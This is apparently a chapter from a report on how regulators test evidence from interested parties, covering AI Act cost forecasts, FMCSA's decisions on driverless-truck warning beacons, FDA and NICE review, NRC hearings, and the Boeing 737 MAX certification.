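A forecast of a rule's total cost can be wrong even when the estimated cost per factory is right. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each, and only 600 do. The forecast of $1 billion is then $400 million too high. If the other 400 factories already met the standard, the agency misjudged conditions before the rule. If they ignored the rule, its benefits will also be smaller than forecast. Harrington and his colleagues found both kinds of error.

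When unit costs turned out lower than forecast, it was usually because companies found cheaper ways to comply. This happened most consistently with rules that put a price on pollution and let firms decide how to reduce it. Before the US acid rain law of 1990, industry forecast costs of up to $1,500 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed. By 1996 a permit to emit a ton cost less than $100, partly because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from the western states affordable. The three economists also suspected that companies correct an agency's cost forecast when it is too low but keep quiet when it is too high.

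Later reviews give less support to a simple discount. In 2005 the White House budget office compared forecasts and outcomes for 47 federal rules. Agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 of them and underestimated it for 14. The Environmental Protection Agency later re-examined a few of its rules and had trouble finding out what companies had spent. An agency can avoid that problem by requiring firms that forecast a cost to report the actual one later.

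Most AI laws are too new for anyone to compare forecasts of their effects with the results, but an agency can still examine a forecast's assumptions. One of the best-known forecasts concerns the European Union's AI Act, whose first duties took effect in 2025. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies.

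The forecast relied on a study for the European Commission, which estimated that compliance would add about 17% to the investment in an AI system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study, objected that the 17% applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the work compliance required. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of all AI systems to be high-risk. If a tenth of AI investment goes into high-risk systems, a 17% cost on that tenth is only 1.7% of total AI investment.

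The objectors were defending their own work for the Commission, so they were not neutral either. But anyone can check in the law that most of its requirements don't apply to every AI system. The forecast could still be too low for some firms, since a small company with one high-risk product would pay the full cost. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which would also postpone any comparison of the forecast with actual costs.

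### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

AI companies often argue that the greatest harm from a rule would be strategic. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for relief from state AI laws, arguing that they could weaken America's lead over China. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it would have to obey those laws, but its argument could still be right. An agency can test each part of the argument separately.

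The claim that a rule delays benefits is true only if the rule slows down the companies it covers. An agency can test this by asking developers when each model was ready, when they released it, and how much staff time compliance took. Requiring a company to publish a safety document it already writes will cause little delay, but requiring it to wait for a licence might cause a lot.

For regulation to put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, the Chinese companies must also escape a similar burden. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. Those rules mainly control content and may be easier or harder to satisfy than American ones, but any comparison should include them. A law that covers every model sold in a market also binds Chinese firms that sell there.

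The delay must then be large compared with the lead. Independent testers can estimate the lead by measuring how long Chinese models take to match an American model's scores on the same tests. Suppose it is six months. A rule that delays every release by two weeks would reduce the lead to five and a half months and leave it there. A rule that slows progress by 5% would shorten it by about 0.6 months a year, eliminating it in ten years. A 25% slowdown would eliminate it in two years. Companies that warn of losing to China should therefore say which kind of delay they expect and how large it would be.

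Other causes may matter more than the rule. Access to advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers also affects the lead, as does theft of models. A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft could slow their work slightly and still preserve their lead.

The hardest claim to test is that losing the lead would do the harm companies fear. The harm depends on the kind of lead, since the country with the best model may not be the one whose businesses or armed forces use AI most. AI developers have no special knowledge of military strategy, so an agency should get evidence on it from defence and intelligence officials, who have their own interests but don't sell the models.

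## What did a regulator find when it examined driverless-truck safety studies?

A long dispute over flashing lights shows how an agency can handle an applicant's safety studies. Whether drivers notice such lights is much easier to check than what would happen if a country lost its lead in AI. In December 2024 the US trucking regulator, FMCSA, rejected two industry studies as insufficient. In October 2026 it accepted the same two studies, together with some new data and a set of conditions.

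When a truck stops on the road or the shoulder for any reason except normal traffic, US rules require its driver to switch on the hazard lights. Within ten minutes, the driver must also set out either three reflective triangles or six flares as warning devices in front of and behind the truck. The required positions change if a bend or the top of a hill within 500 feet might hide the devices.

A truck with nobody on board can't comply, so Waymo and the truck developer Aurora asked for a five-year exemption. FMCSA (2023) invited public comments on their request in March 2023. The companies wanted to use *beacons*, flashing amber lights fixed high on the cab, on trucks with Level 4 automation. These trucks drive without human help on certain roads and in certain conditions. The companies said that the triangle rule would hold back driverless trucks, but as with Zoox, the agency was not deciding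 whether the software drives safely.

The law allowed the exemption only if it was likely to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or greater than" the level without it. The applicants had to show this, though "likely" is a fairly modest standard. The law does not specify how much worse the beacons could be and still count as equivalent.

### Two studies of how motorists react

Waymo paid for the first study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute finished in August 2022. The institute had 48 people drive on a closed track in Virginia, 24 by day and 24 at night. They came upon a stopped truck in three places: on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers recorded whether drivers noticed the truck and responded properly when it had beacons and when it had triangles. They concluded that participants preferred the beacons.

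Aurora ran the second study itself and reported it that October. Its staff parked a truck on the shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. They tested beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes in each of eight scenarios, which covered a straight road, a left curve, a right curve and the far side of a hill crest, by day and by night. Aurora reported that similar proportions of motorists responded to each device and moved over to leave more room, and that they responded at similar distances.

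Each study had an advantage the other lacked. The institute could ask its drivers what they had seen, while Aurora's motorists didn't know anyone was watching and were driving at normal highway speeds. Both studies used drivers' reactions as a substitute for crashes, which are far too rare to count in a few hours.

### Why the agency refused

FMCSA received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the request, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral. Most supporters were developers, truck makers and trade groups, but they also included a police union and the Institute for Safer Trucking. Those with concerns included transport unions, towing companies, road-safety campaigners and the truckers' association OOIDA. Waymo and Aurora answered in two and a half pages and added no evidence.

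FMCSA explained its refusal in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). Its most damaging objection was that neither study had a *baseline*, a test of how motorists react to a stopped truck with no beacons or triangles. A driver who slows down near a large truck may be reacting to the truck itself. The Motor Vehicle Lighting Supplier Safety Institute had raised this problem in its comment. The problem was especially serious for the beacons because they sit at the front of the cab, so a motorist coming from behind may see the back of the trailer first.

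Commenters had also worried about bends and hills, because a beacon stays on the cab, while a human driver can place a triangle far enough behind the truck for motorists to see it before they reach the bend. FMCSA agreed, and found support in Waymo's study. On the curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck when it had beacons, compared with all 12 when it had triangles. The study's tables do not make clear whether one or two of the 12 drivers missed the beacons on the curve at night. Agency staff also looked up one of Aurora's curves on Google Maps and found a speed limit of 75 miles per hour, which suggests a gentle bend.

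In Aurora's study, the share of motorists who responded was 2.75% higher with beacons overall, but lower with beacons in five of the eight scenarios. The beacons may have led by more in the other three, which would explain the higher overall share. FMCSA calculated that Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. When the institute asked its participants which device better signalled a stopped truck, eight in ten of those who answered chose triangles.

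The agency did not credit these last points, or the count of 9 out of 12, to any commenter. Its staff seem to have found them by reading the studies' tables and appendices, which the applicants had summarised more favourably.

Other objections concerned untested conditions. Neither report described the weather or covered trailers of different heights, although a tall trailer might block the view of a light on the cab. In both studies, people had apparently switched on the beacons, so there was no evidence that an automated truck would do so in time. When commenters asked what would happen if the power failed, the applicants replied that companies "can and should" design the beacons to survive a single fault, but did not show how.

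FMCSA also thought the request was too broad, as several unions and campaigners had argued. It covered "similarly situated companies" across the country and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", so a firm could have fitted its own version of the lights and decided for itself that they qualified. The agency described this as exempting "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles". But it invited the companies to reapply, and suggested that a request for named companies to use better-defined beacons in particular places might succeed.

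### What would count as equivalent?

Some of the agency's own reasoning was weak. FMCSA wrote that the beacons had performed "significantly worse" on the daytime curve, but the difference between 9 and 12 is not statistically significant. Three of the 24 drivers missed the truck, and all three were in the 12-driver beacon group. If the beacons made no difference and these three drivers would have missed the truck anyway, there is about an 11% chance that all three would be in that group (220 of the 2,024 ways to pick three drivers from 24). This is the one-sided *p*-value of Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want it to be 5% or less.

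The count of five scenarios out of eight is even weaker evidence. If the devices were equally good and each scenario were a coin toss, beacons would do worse in at least five of them 36% of the time.

The applicants couldn't claim that the beacons were equivalent to triangles just because the difference wasn't statistically significant, since small studies often miss real differences. With 12 drivers in each group and no misses with triangles, four drivers would have had to miss the beacons for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A company that wanted to find "no significant difference" could do so by testing very few people.

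To show *equivalence*, an applicant must establish that two options differ by less than a stated margin. It should choose the margin before the test, based on how large a loss of safety would matter. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. The table shows how FMCSA could have interpreted different results if it had been willing to accept a drop of up to 5 percentage points in the share of drivers who noticed the beacons. The last result is roughly the 95% interval for the daytime curve.

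| Share of drivers who notice beacons, compared with triangles | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Between 3 points lower and 2 points higher | Equivalent |
| Between 12 and 6 points lower | Beacons are worse |
| Between 53 points lower and 4 points higher | Too little data to tell |

The law also accepts a device that is safer than triangles, so the applicants only had to show that beacons were not worse by more than the margin. The Swedish breast-screening researchers used the same kind of test, called a non-inferiority test. If 95% of drivers notice each device, a study would need about 300 drivers per device to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. Waymo's study had 12 drivers per device at each place and time of day.

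Aurora's study was much larger, and FMCSA understated its size by measuring it in minutes rather than vehicles. If about half of the 7,000 vehicles passed each device, the overall difference in response would be accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that motorists on this stretch of Interstate 45 responded to a truck with beacons about as often as to one with triangles. But the motorists all passed the same few spots during a few short sessions, and the beacons came first each time, so a change in light or traffic could have affected the comparison. Observing ten times as many vehicles on the same road would still not show how the beacons perform in fog or around a sharp bend or, without a baseline, what the motorists were reacting to.

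The refusal was therefore correct on the evidence. FMCSA hadn't shown that beacons are worse, but it didn't have to, because the applicants bore the burden of proof.

### A year of three-month waivers

Aurora sued the Department of Transportation, FMCSA and the heads of both in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. A new administration took office the same month. That October, FMCSA let Aurora use the beacons under a *waiver*, which lasts at most three months and must meet the same safety test as an exemption. Unlike a waiver, an exemption requires the agency to publish the application and invite comments first. Two weeks after the waiver began, CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025) reported that the agency had not yet published it in the Federal Register.

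FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set terms that dealt with many of the objections about equipment. The beacons had to meet colour and brightness specifications and be mounted at least 100 inches above the ground. They also had to have more than one power source and start flashing within ten minutes of a stop. Trucks had to stay mainly on Interstates and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies had to report within five days any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on. They also had to report mileage, beacon use and malfunctions, but could ask the agency to keep that information confidential.

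FMCSA promised to reissue the waiver every three months unless a problem arose, and did so in January, April and July 2026, giving Aurora a year's permission in total. The law allows such waivers only for "unique" events. In April, when it was granting the third consecutive waiver, FMCSA (2026) told Aurora in a letter that the waiver qualified because no truck had ever operated without a driver who could set out warning devices.

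The same letter explains why the agency changed its mind about the two studies. It argues that the waiver was narrower than the original request because other companies had to notify the agency and certify that they met the terms. This difference is fairly small, since a company could join by emailing a certification under penalty of perjury and start within one business day. The truck developer Kodiak had already joined. But FMCSA would at least know who was using the beacons, which it would not have known under the 2023 request.

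Restricting trucks mainly to Interstates was a better answer. These roads have fewer sharp bends and steep crests, so FMCSA discounted the curve and crest results in Aurora's study. On straight roads, it called the differences between beacons and triangles "immaterial" because they were less than 0.4%. But with about 440 vehicles for each device in each scenario, the true difference could be several percentage points in either direction. In 2024 FMCSA had treated a difference that could easily be chance as evidence that beacons were worse. This time it concluded from a small measured difference that they were no worse, without stating how large a difference would matter or calculating a confidence interval.

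Researchers have never established whether triangles and flares reduce crashes, or by how much. FMCSA's most important new argument was that, since nobody knows how much safety the existing rule provides, evidence that motorists respond to triangles and beacons at similar rates was reasonable support for the waiver. This argument has some merit. If triangles don't reduce crashes, a truck without them is just as safe, and the exemption passes the legal test however poor the beacons are. If triangles do help, they presumably do so by making motorists react, and a beacon that causes the same reactions should help too.

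The second half of the argument fails if motorists in the studies were reacting to the truck and its hazard lights. Triangles might then still prevent crashes that beacons don't where a bend hides the truck, and the studies would not show it. A baseline test with hazard lights alone would help settle the question. With Aurora's design, it would take another 64 minutes at the roadside, in eight-minute sessions. Drivers already have up to ten minutes to set out triangles, so these sessions would expose motorists to little they don't already encounter.

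### Ten hours without a crash

Aurora applied for a new five-year exemption in 2026. FMCSA's April notice of the application, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), lists the evidence as the two studies from 2022 and data from the first three months of the waiver. In those three months, 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for a total of nearly ten hours. Aurora knew of no malfunctions, and nobody had crashed into a truck while its beacons were on.

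Beacons matter only when a truck has stopped, so the relevant figure is ten hours, not half a million miles. Ten hours can establish little about the crash rate. By the *rule of three*, a formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to self-driving cars, *T* hours with no crashes give 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/*T* per hour.

With no crashes in ten hours, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.3 per hour. The data therefore rule out only rates above one crash every three hours and twenty minutes with the beacons, and rates that high were not a concern. To rule out more than one crash per 10,000 hours, Aurora would need about 30,000 hours without a crash.

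FMCSA won't have 30,000 hours of beacon use soon. At the rate in the waiver data, each truck uses its beacons for about 1.2 hours a year. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks when it applied and expected to have thousands within five years. Even with 3,000 trucks from the first day, it would take about eight and a half years to accumulate 30,000 hours, and the exemption would last five. FMCSA will probably have to rely on motorists' reactions for much longer than one might expect from its crash reports.

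The ten hours are more useful as evidence of reliability. The 2022 studies had not shown that automated trucks would operate the beacons properly, and the waiver data provide some of the missing evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of stops, because a hundred short stops test the switch much better than five long ones, but the notice gives only the total time.

The waiver could have produced much better evidence about how motorists behave around stopped trucks, but FMCSA asked companies to report crashes and malfunctions, not the behavior of other drivers. Aurora had used sensors on a parked truck to record passing traffic in 2022. If traffic was as heavy during the waiver, about 33,000 vehicles would have passed its trucks in those ten hours, more than four times as many as in the original study, and probably in more varied places and weather. Aurora would still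 have needed trucks with triangles for comparison.

### What had changed by the time of the grant?

FMCSA granted the exemption effective 7 October 2026 and published its decision in the Federal Register two days later. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the exemption lasts until October 2031 and covers Aurora and any other company that notifies the agency and shows it meets the conditions. The beacons must now come on within five minutes instead of ten. Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes.

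The agency concluded from Aurora's earlier studies and test data that, with the new requirements, trucks with beacons would be at least as safe as trucks with warning triangles. It also counted as a benefit that nobody would have to walk into traffic to place a triangle. In 2024 it had disregarded this benefit because the exemption was for trucks without drivers. The later view is defensible because, without an exemption, Aurora would probably have to keep a person on board to set out the triangles, and that person would face the danger.

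OOIDA objected that the evidence did not reflect the range of weather, lighting, traffic and roads that trucks encounter. Others warned again that curves, hills and trailers might block the lights. One supporter, whose comment CDLLife published, dismissed worries about blind corners as unlikely "what-if" scenarios. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that driverless-truck companies welcomed the decision, while OOIDA continued to question the beacons' safety.

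The table compares the main objections of 2024 with what Aurora and FMCSA had done about them.

| Objection in 2024 | Response by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vague description of the beacons | Fixed standards for mounting and brightness |
| A power fault could disable them | Companies must provide backup power |
| No way to monitor safety | Crash reports and regular reports |
| Any company could use the exemption | Any company still can, once it notifies FMCSA and shows that it complies |
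| No test of automated operation | Nearly ten hours of use with no known faults |
| Poor visibility on curves and hills | Limits on where trucks can operate, but no new study in Aurora's application |
| No baseline | No new study in Aurora's application |
| Untested weather and trailer heights | No new study in Aurora's application |

The conditions changed most, and they improved. In 2024 FMCSA had told the companies how to fix the problems with equipment and monitoring, and it then wrote those fixes into the waiver. The scope changed less. The agency had suggested an exemption for specified companies in particular locations, but it granted one open to the whole industry. Cruz describes the geographical limit as each vehicle's validated operating area, which could be looser than the waivers' restriction to mainly Interstates. If FMCSA has dropped that restriction, it has lost its best answer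 to the objection about curves.

Aurora's application offered the same evidence that FMCSA had found inadequate on whether motorists notice beacons as readily as triangles. In 2024, the agency had held uncertainty about what motorists were reacting to against the applicants, but by 2026 it treated uncertainty about whether triangles work as a point in Aurora's favour. FMCSA had in effect lowered the standard of proof, although the wording of the law was the same.

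A change of policy probably explains part of this. In its April letter, FMCSA said the waiver was in the public interest because it would promote innovation and enable commercial deployment. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in September the Department of Transportation published a strategy for automated vehicles, with plans for driverless-truck rules and interstate freight corridors. But FMCSA had endorsed innovation even when it refused the first application, and the lawsuit may also have played a part. The published reasons don't show how much each of these influences mattered.

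The beacons may work as well as triangles, or better, since they can start flashing immediately, while a driver may take ten minutes to set out triangles. FMCSA could still find out by requiring Aurora to run the missing baseline test, and it has until 2031 to decide whether to renew the exemption.

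## Does review by opponents and independent experts improve decisions?

The beacon studies looked weaker after people with a reason to find fault had read them. A commenter noticed the missing baseline, and agency staff found unfavourable results in the tables. In *adversarial review*, evidence is examined by people who are assigned to find its flaws or have an interest in finding them. Some regulators do this routinely, and researchers have measured part of its effect, mostly in medicine.

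### The FDA reruns the analysis

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the FDA data on each patient as well as its own summary. FDA statisticians compare the company's analysis with the plan it filed before the trial, rerun the analysis, and try other reasonable methods. FDA doctors read individual records to see whether the company misclassified deaths or side effects, and inspectors visit some of the trial hospitals. The agency publishes most of these reviews for drugs it approves.

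Independent review can change the conclusion drawn from a company's trial, as it did with the painkiller celecoxib. In 2000, JAMA published a trial, paid for by the drug's maker, in which celecoxib appeared to cause fewer serious ulcers than older painkillers. The article covered six months of treatment, but the FDA had data from the whole trial, which lasted about a year or more. Most of the advantage disappeared in the full data, and the agency kept the ulcer warning on the label.

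Reviewers can also be wrong. In 2010 an FDA doctor, Thomas Marciniak, reviewed patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and argued that the company's handling of them had hidden heart problems. The FDA restricted the drug and ordered an independent re-examination. A team at Duke University reached results close to the company's original ones, and the agency lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. The Duke team could check Marciniak's findings as well as the company's because the records still existed.

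For difficult decisions, the FDA can also convene an advisory committee, made up mainly of outside scientists and doctors. The company and the agency's staff each present their view of the evidence, usually in public, and members of the public may speak. The committee then votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%). The agency approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported (97%) and 20 of the 60 that they opposed (33%).

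The 33% figure makes the FDA look more defiant than it was. Of the 66 drugs that received negative votes, the FDA had approved only 8 a year later. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one, so many companies may have submitted better evidence in the meantime. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to review that evidence, and only eight drugs received a second vote in twelve years.

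When the FDA overruled its advisers, the results varied. Committees wanted to wait for further trials of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both without waiting. The later selinexor trial succeeded. Another olaparib trial suggested that some patients died sooner on the drug than on chemotherapy, and in 2022 its maker withdrew the use for which the FDA had first approved it. The FDA also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Three cases are too few to show whether the committees or the agency has better judgement.

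The 88% agreement also doesn't prove that committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may simply predict what the agency would do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants. The agency has some room to do so. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the people who sat on committees in those years were temporary members. Their majority view matched the FDA's action in 88% of meetings, compared with 81% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be chance.

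The agency can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not calling a committee meeting. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. According to an earlier study that Daval's team cites, more than half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021.

### NICE buys criticism of every application

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England should pay for. It routinely sends each company's submission to outside critics. The central figure in a submission is usually the extra cost per *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health.

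The company submits its clinical evidence and a working economic model. NICE passes them to an independent review group, usually a university team, which receives the same public money whatever it concludes. The group sends the company questions, checks whether the submission follows NICE's methods, and looks for evidence or interpretations the company left out, as *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes for one drug. Finally, it changes doubtful assumptions in the model and recalculates the cost. A NICE committee reads both sides' work, usually publishes a draft for comment, and makes its recommendation.

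The model stays confidential, but the reviewers can open and change it. An agency can therefore let critics examine a firm's secrets without revealing them to its rivals. NHTSA could have hired reviewers on these terms to read the parts of Zoox's application that the public couldn't see.

*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) looked at 100 appraisals completed between 2009 and 2014. In 93 of them, the reviewers recalculated the company's figure at least once, and the median was seven times. About a third of these reviews corrected outright errors, and 89% changed an assumption that was a matter of judgement. In one model, for example, the company had assumed a better quality of life for one group of patients in remission than for another. The reviewers saw no reason for the difference, and removing it raised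 the cost per QALY by about 11%.

The recalculations clearly influenced 72% of NICE's draft recommendations and 47% of its final ones. Several of the researchers work at universities that carry out these reviews, so they have an interest in showing that the reviews matter. But they counted a recalculation as influential only where NICE's document explicitly linked it to the recommendation.

*Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (Ball, Levine and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 decisions on cancer drugs in Britain, Canada and Australia. Where the British figures were public, the companies' cost estimates averaged about $66,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and the reviewers' averaged about $113,000. In Canada, the companies' estimates averaged $110,000 and the reviewers' $201,000. Yet NICE, the British agency, recommended 94% of the drugs, and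 Canada's agency recommended 78%.

Reviewers can affect what a health service pays for a drug without getting the drug refused, because the company can cut its price. Suppose a drug adds £30,000 to the cost of treating a patient, and the company estimates that it adds one QALY. If reviewers lower the estimate to 0.6, the cost per QALY rises to £50,000. The company can bring it back to £30,000 by cutting the price until the added cost is £18,000. Ball and colleagues note that the reviews serve as a basis for price negotiations in Canada and, to a lesser extent, in Britain. In Carroll's sample, 18% of the drafts were positive, but 72 of the 100 appraisals ended in a positive recommendation.

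These studies show that reviewers change the numbers, but nobody goes back to measure whether the new numbers are closer to the truth. People paid to criticise might overdo it. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of cancer drugs. The company's estimate fell within the reviewers' range only 26% of the time, but that range was very wide, from an average of about $166,000 per QALY to $365,000. In 14 cases the reviewers' low estimate was below the company's figure, so they don't always push the cost up.

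### Putting a reactor on trial

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets opponents take part in licensing almost as they would in a lawsuit. When a company applies for a licence, the NRC announces that people may request a hearing. An opponent, or *intervenor*, has to show that the licence could affect them and raise at least one specific objection with some support. If a board of legal and technical judges accepts the objection for a hearing, the parties exchange documents, and witnesses give sworn testimony and answer questions about it. The board then publishes its decision and reasons, and the losing side can appeal.

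Formal hearings on nuclear power date from a time when one agency both promoted the technology and judged its safety. A study cited in NRC (1999) concluded that the agency used the hearings to address the fear that promoting nuclear power would distort its judgement.

Boards have occasionally changed the outcome. In January 1984 one refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it was not satisfied with quality control during construction. The refusal led to more inspections and another hearing, which produced better evidence, and the plant received its licence later that year.

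Such cases are too rare for anyone to calculate a success rate. According to an NRC caseload report, 22 proceedings began in 1996 and 1997, only two of them about reactor licences, and most proceedings end before a decision on the merits. Many are settled, which may improve safety but leaves no ruling on who was right.

The main objection to these hearings is delay. Reactors entering the process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to start commercial operation, while those entering in 1970 could expect to take more than twelve years. Another NRC document takes these figures from a 1981 article by James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa, who held intervenors partly responsible. But many other things changed in those years. An analysis of individual licensing cases found that most delays came from the agency's uncertainty about reactor safety, and that attempts to stall through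 procedure mostly failed.

An opponent who expects to lose can still gain from delay, because the applicant pays interest on an idle project. The NRC has proposed clear deadlines for contested hearings. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, welcomed the deadlines and also wants strict rules to exclude immaterial objections. Deadlines are a fair way to limit stalling if opponents get the documents early enough to use them.

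### Agreeing on the test first

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a new test together, whereas opponents in a hearing argue about existing evidence. The researchers state beforehand what each expects and which results would count against them. A neutral third party usually runs the experiment and analyses the results, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds such projects.

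One of the earliest collaborations between opponents concerned whether people work harder towards goals they helped set. Gary Latham had found that helping to set goals made little difference, while Miriam Erez had found that it mattered a lot. In the 1980s they designed experiments together, with a colleague as mediator, and traced much of the disagreement to the instructions. Latham had given people a reason for the goals he assigned, while Erez had only told them what the goals were. Neither would probably have found this by rereading the other's results.

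Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side more. As Kahneman put it in *Adversarial Collaboration*, "People don't change their minds." Yet most participants rated the work as better than their other research, and none rated it as worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

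Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people for the survey, but the only ones who replied had finished or nearly finished their project, so it includes nobody who had abandoned a collaboration. The participants were also judging their own work.

A regulator needs a result that neither side can later dismiss by attacking the method, even if the opponents don't change their minds. Aurora and the critics of its beacons could have agreed on a baseline test and on how large a difference would matter. An applicant who expects to lose has reason to refuse such a test, but an agency can make it a condition of approval.

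### When the reviewers worked for Boeing

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of letting an applicant employ the reviewers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, while Boeing's internal organisation had 1,500.

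The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but many of its staff didn't know how powerful it had become. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that in 2012 Boeing gave it two lines in a 482-slide presentation, describing it as a minor change that worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail more than four times as far, without pointing this out to the FAA's certification engineers. FAA flight-test staff knew of the wider range, but the official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals did not. The agency also handed final approval of the system back to Boeing.

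*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegated employees knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to. In 2013 another delegated employee agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

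In Boeing's own 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they faced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The inquiries differed over blame. The Democratic staff accused Boeing of concealment and concluded that the industry had captured the FAA. The committee's leading Republicans, in a statement carried by AJOT, stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed review. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, agreed in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. But it found that the process had left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS and had not ensured that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough.

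Boeing replied that it had cooperated with the investigations and improved its work with the FAA. It admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, but a jury later acquitted one of them.

Delegation is defensible because aircraft makers employ many of the people who understand new designs best, and because flying had become very safe under this system. But the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, so a mistake or omission by Boeing kept MCAS from reaching the people who might have questioned it. After the first crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment.

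### Who comments on rules?

US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and respond to the important ones. This could give every rule many unpaid critics, but most of the detailed criticism comes from the businesses the rule would affect.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They compared each proposed rule with the final version and with the changes commenters had requested. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no clear effect. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

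Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found an even greater imbalance in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. More than half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups. Before the agency proposed a rule, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Most of the significant changes made after the comments weakened the rules.

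Neither study proves that the agencies made worse decisions. Companies know what a filter costs and whether it fits their factories, so their comments may deserve more attention. A draft rule may also be too strict. But if nobody answers industry's comments, the agency has no easy way to tell a practical correction from a self-serving one.

### Paying opponents and giving them data

Opponents also select evidence. A union or a rival company may report only the crash or failed test that helps its case. An agency should ask opponents for their data, methods and funding, just as it asks the applicant, because requiring disclosure from only one side would leave the evidence biased toward the other.

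California partly remedies the lack of money. Groups that take part in electricity and gas price cases there can recover their costs from the utilities if the state's regulator finds that they made a substantial contribution to its decision, even if they didn't win everything they asked for. But they have to pay their experts first and wait to be reimbursed, and they depend on a regulator they may be criticising to value their work. Congress, by contrast, forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to pay intervenors.

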